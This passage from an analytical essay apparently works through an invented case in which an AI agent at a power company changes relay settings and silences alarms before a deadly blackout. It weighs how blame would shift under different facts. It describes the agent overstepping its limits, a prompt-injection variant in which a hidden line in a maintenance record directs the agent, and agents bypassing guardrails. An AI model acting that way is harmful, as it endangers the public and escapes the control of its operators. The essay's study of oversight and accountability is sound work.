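The record of 2026 is evidence that parties don't always choose the account that harms them least. Hugging Face, the victim, thanked OpenAI, and OpenAI described its own failure as grave. After a blackout, parties would have further reasons to depart from their apparent interests, though these reasons are inferences.

The companies' future plans may discourage them from blaming each other. A developer that wants to sell agents to fifty other power companies may accept part of the blame and announce a better product rather than spend a year calling this one incompetent. A power company that plans to replace half its maintenance planners with agents might defend the agent and blame the storm, even though blaming the developer would help it in court.

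People within a company also have different interests. Dickinson Wright's list of the people behind an agent runs from the developer to the employee who set it to work. Managers at both companies would find it convenient to blame the supervisor who approved the batches. But she might have an email exchange in which she asked for a better screen and her manager told her to keep up with the schedule.

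Advocates often have no money at stake, and their accounts tend to follow what they already know and believe. An engineer who has spent thirty years on power grids will notice the missing transformers, a researcher who studies misaligned models will notice the relay trick, and both could be right.

### Changing one fact at a time

The table shows how each account would fare if one fact in the story were different. These are untested judgements about an invented case.

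| Account | An attacker directed the agent | The developer had logged warnings | The power company had switched off approval | The model's weights were public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad configuration | Survives | Weaker | Much stronger | Stronger |
| Unforeseeable behaviour | Gives way to blaming the attacker | Fails | Survives | Survives |
| Competitive race | Weaker | Survives, but as an admission | Weaker | Weaker |
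| Defective product | Survives if the agent was easy to fool | Stronger | Weaker | Much weaker |
| Undisclosed limits | Weaker | Much stronger | Survives if the manual encouraged it | Depends on what the developer published |
| Frontier capability | Survives, as a fear of misuse | Stronger | Weaker | Stronger |
| Corporate negligence | Survives | Much stronger against the developer | Much stronger against the power company | Survives, mainly against the power company |
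| Weak infrastructure | Stronger | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Overreaction | Stronger | Weaker | Stronger | Weaker |

Suppose an attacker had used prompt injection, hiding a line in a maintenance record that told the agent to raise the relay levels, and the agent had obeyed. The cause would then be intentional, the agent would be close to Stone's mechanical type, and both companies could present themselves as victims, as Johnson & Johnson did after the Tylenol murders. If the attacker worked for a foreign government, American politicians of both parties would probably prefer this account to any other. The account would not fully protect the companies, since participants in the bank experiments still blamed a careless developer heavily when a user had ordered the crime. People would also ask why an agent with access to the grid took orders from a maintenance record.

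Suppose there was no attacker, but eleven weeks earlier the same model had widened the alarm limits at a gas company and the developer's monitoring had flagged the change. Developers that monitor their customers' use will collect records like this. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) mentions a team that detects and monitors violations. Once the flag becomes public, people will no longer believe the accident account and will argue about who saw the flag.

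The developer could truthfully say that the warning was one among thousands. Florida's complaint against OpenAI alleges that, by late September 2026, AI developers were looking into tens of thousands of instances of their products bypassing guardrails or misbehaving in similar ways. But a company that has had thousands of warnings about agents overstepping can hardly claim to be surprised by the next case. The developer might also say that it had a duty to keep the gas company's records secret, and a confidentiality clause like Anthropic's would support that claim. That duty would cover the gas company's name and files, but the developer could still have warned every customer in general terms.

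If the power company had switched off human approval, the developer's account of bad configuration would become the strongest. The company would have broken a rule like OpenAI's on critical infrastructure, and the public would understand the mistake immediately. The company's one good remaining question would be whether approval would have made any difference, since in the original story a supervisor approved all 90 closures. Everett Lupton, a lawyer who writes about technology, told Live Science that nobody can keep track of every action an advanced agent takes. The developer would need to show that a person would have seen the change and refused it. Boeing relied on a similar assumption about how quickly pilots would react.

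The case changes most if the model's weights were public. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model without the developer. The power company would have run the agent on its own servers, where the developer could not see what it was doing. The company might also have altered the model, and might have paid nobody for it. The developer would have a strong argument that its role ended when it published the model. Advocates who blame capability would reply that publishing was the mistake, because nobody can recall a copy. The shutdown that the AI Kill Switch Act requires would also not affect copies on other people's machines.

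### Who holds the records

Most of the evidence for all of these accounts would be stored on the two companies' computers. The power company's control system would record which settings changed, when, and under which login. The developer's servers would hold the instructions, the agent's written reasoning and the commands it sent. The power company could therefore show what happened to the relays without showing why, and the developer could show how vague the instructions had been.

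Both sets are necessary because an agent's own description of its work is unreliable. Degioanni argues that oversight has to rest on records the agent can't modify, not on what it reports about itself. Anthropic found something similar in 2026, when it withdrew claims about what Claude had believed. After the blackout, newspapers would treat a line of reasoning such as "the supervisor will approve this" as a confession, although it might not explain the agent's behaviour at all.

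Under its contracts, Anthropic treats everything a business customer sends and receives as the customer's confidential information, so it could not simply release the transcript to defend itself, though it could disclose what a law or court order required. It also promises to destroy such material on request, except for back-up copies and anything it must keep by law. In its older terms, OpenAI promised to delete a customer's content within 30 days of the end of the contract, with a similar exception. American courts expect companies to preserve evidence once they can foresee a lawsuit, so deliberate deletion after 200 deaths would be reckless. Innocent deletion is more likely, because in the first weeks everyone would be blaming the ice and it might not occur to anyone to save a scheduling assistant's records.

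Both sets of terms also send disputes between the two companies to private arbitration. An arbitrator could decide who was at fault for the login without the public seeing the reasons. The families are not parties to that contract, so the records would probably become public mainly through their lawsuits.

Outsiders can sometimes link an incident to a developer without seeing the developer's logs. In May 2026 an attack involving hundreds of packages hit RubyGems, a registry of free software. Independent researchers later linked it to OpenAI's agents because some package names contained "oai" and the code looked machine-written. OpenAI said it was investigating, according to Dickinson Wright. Such evidence can suggest whose agents were involved, but it reveals little about what anyone at the developer knew.

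### Who speaks first

The power company would have to explain the blackout within hours, probably before it knew about the relays. It would say, truthfully, that an ice storm had damaged its equipment, and the public would at first see the blackout as an accident. The developer might learn of its part from the news, or weeks later from its own records.

The company would then have to choose whether to challenge the accident story. Silence would suit both companies for a while, but the events of 2026 suggest that it is risky because the victim can go public first, as Hugging Face did. Australia's government has criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to tell it that an agent had broken into a Medicare statistics site. If one company suspected that the other was about to talk, it would have a strong reason to publish first and choose which records people saw.

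Speaking first probably helps, because reporters and politicians build their questions on the first explanation they hear. But an early account can backfire, as the Spanish government's did after the Madrid bombings. The experiments on blame for AI gave participants all the facts at once, so they don't show how much a first account helps when later evidence contradicts it.

### What an independent investigator could check

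US regulators can demand records from power companies, which must follow reliability standards, but no federal agency has comparable routine access to how a developer trained its model. A blackout inquiry would probably reveal a lot about logins, batches and transformers, and much less about why the agent silenced alarms rather than leave orders open. The limited terms of the outside investigation at OpenAI had a similar effect. The blackout report could unintentionally favour the accounts that blame the power company and the grid, because those are the ones investigators could document.

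An investigator with full access could read the agent's logs and also put it back in the same situation, which is impossible with a dead pilot. She could give it the same backlog with an explicit instruction not to change any settings. If it changed them anyway, the case for blaming bad configuration would be much weaker. She could also give the backlog to rival developers' models. If they all raised the relay levels, that would support the accounts based on capability or competition. If only this one did, the developer would have to explain what it had done differently. Finally, she could show other supervisors the 90 closures on a screen that included the settings and count how many they approved.

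These tests need the exact version of the model that the power company used. Developers update their agents often, and Mayer Brown already expects disputes over updates that make an agent worse. If the developer had replaced that version and kept no copy, nobody could run the tests. If the weights were public, the problem would be much smaller, because anyone who had downloaded the model could run the tests. Otherwise the developer would have to preserve the old version within days of the storm, possibly before anybody knew that an agent had touched the relays.
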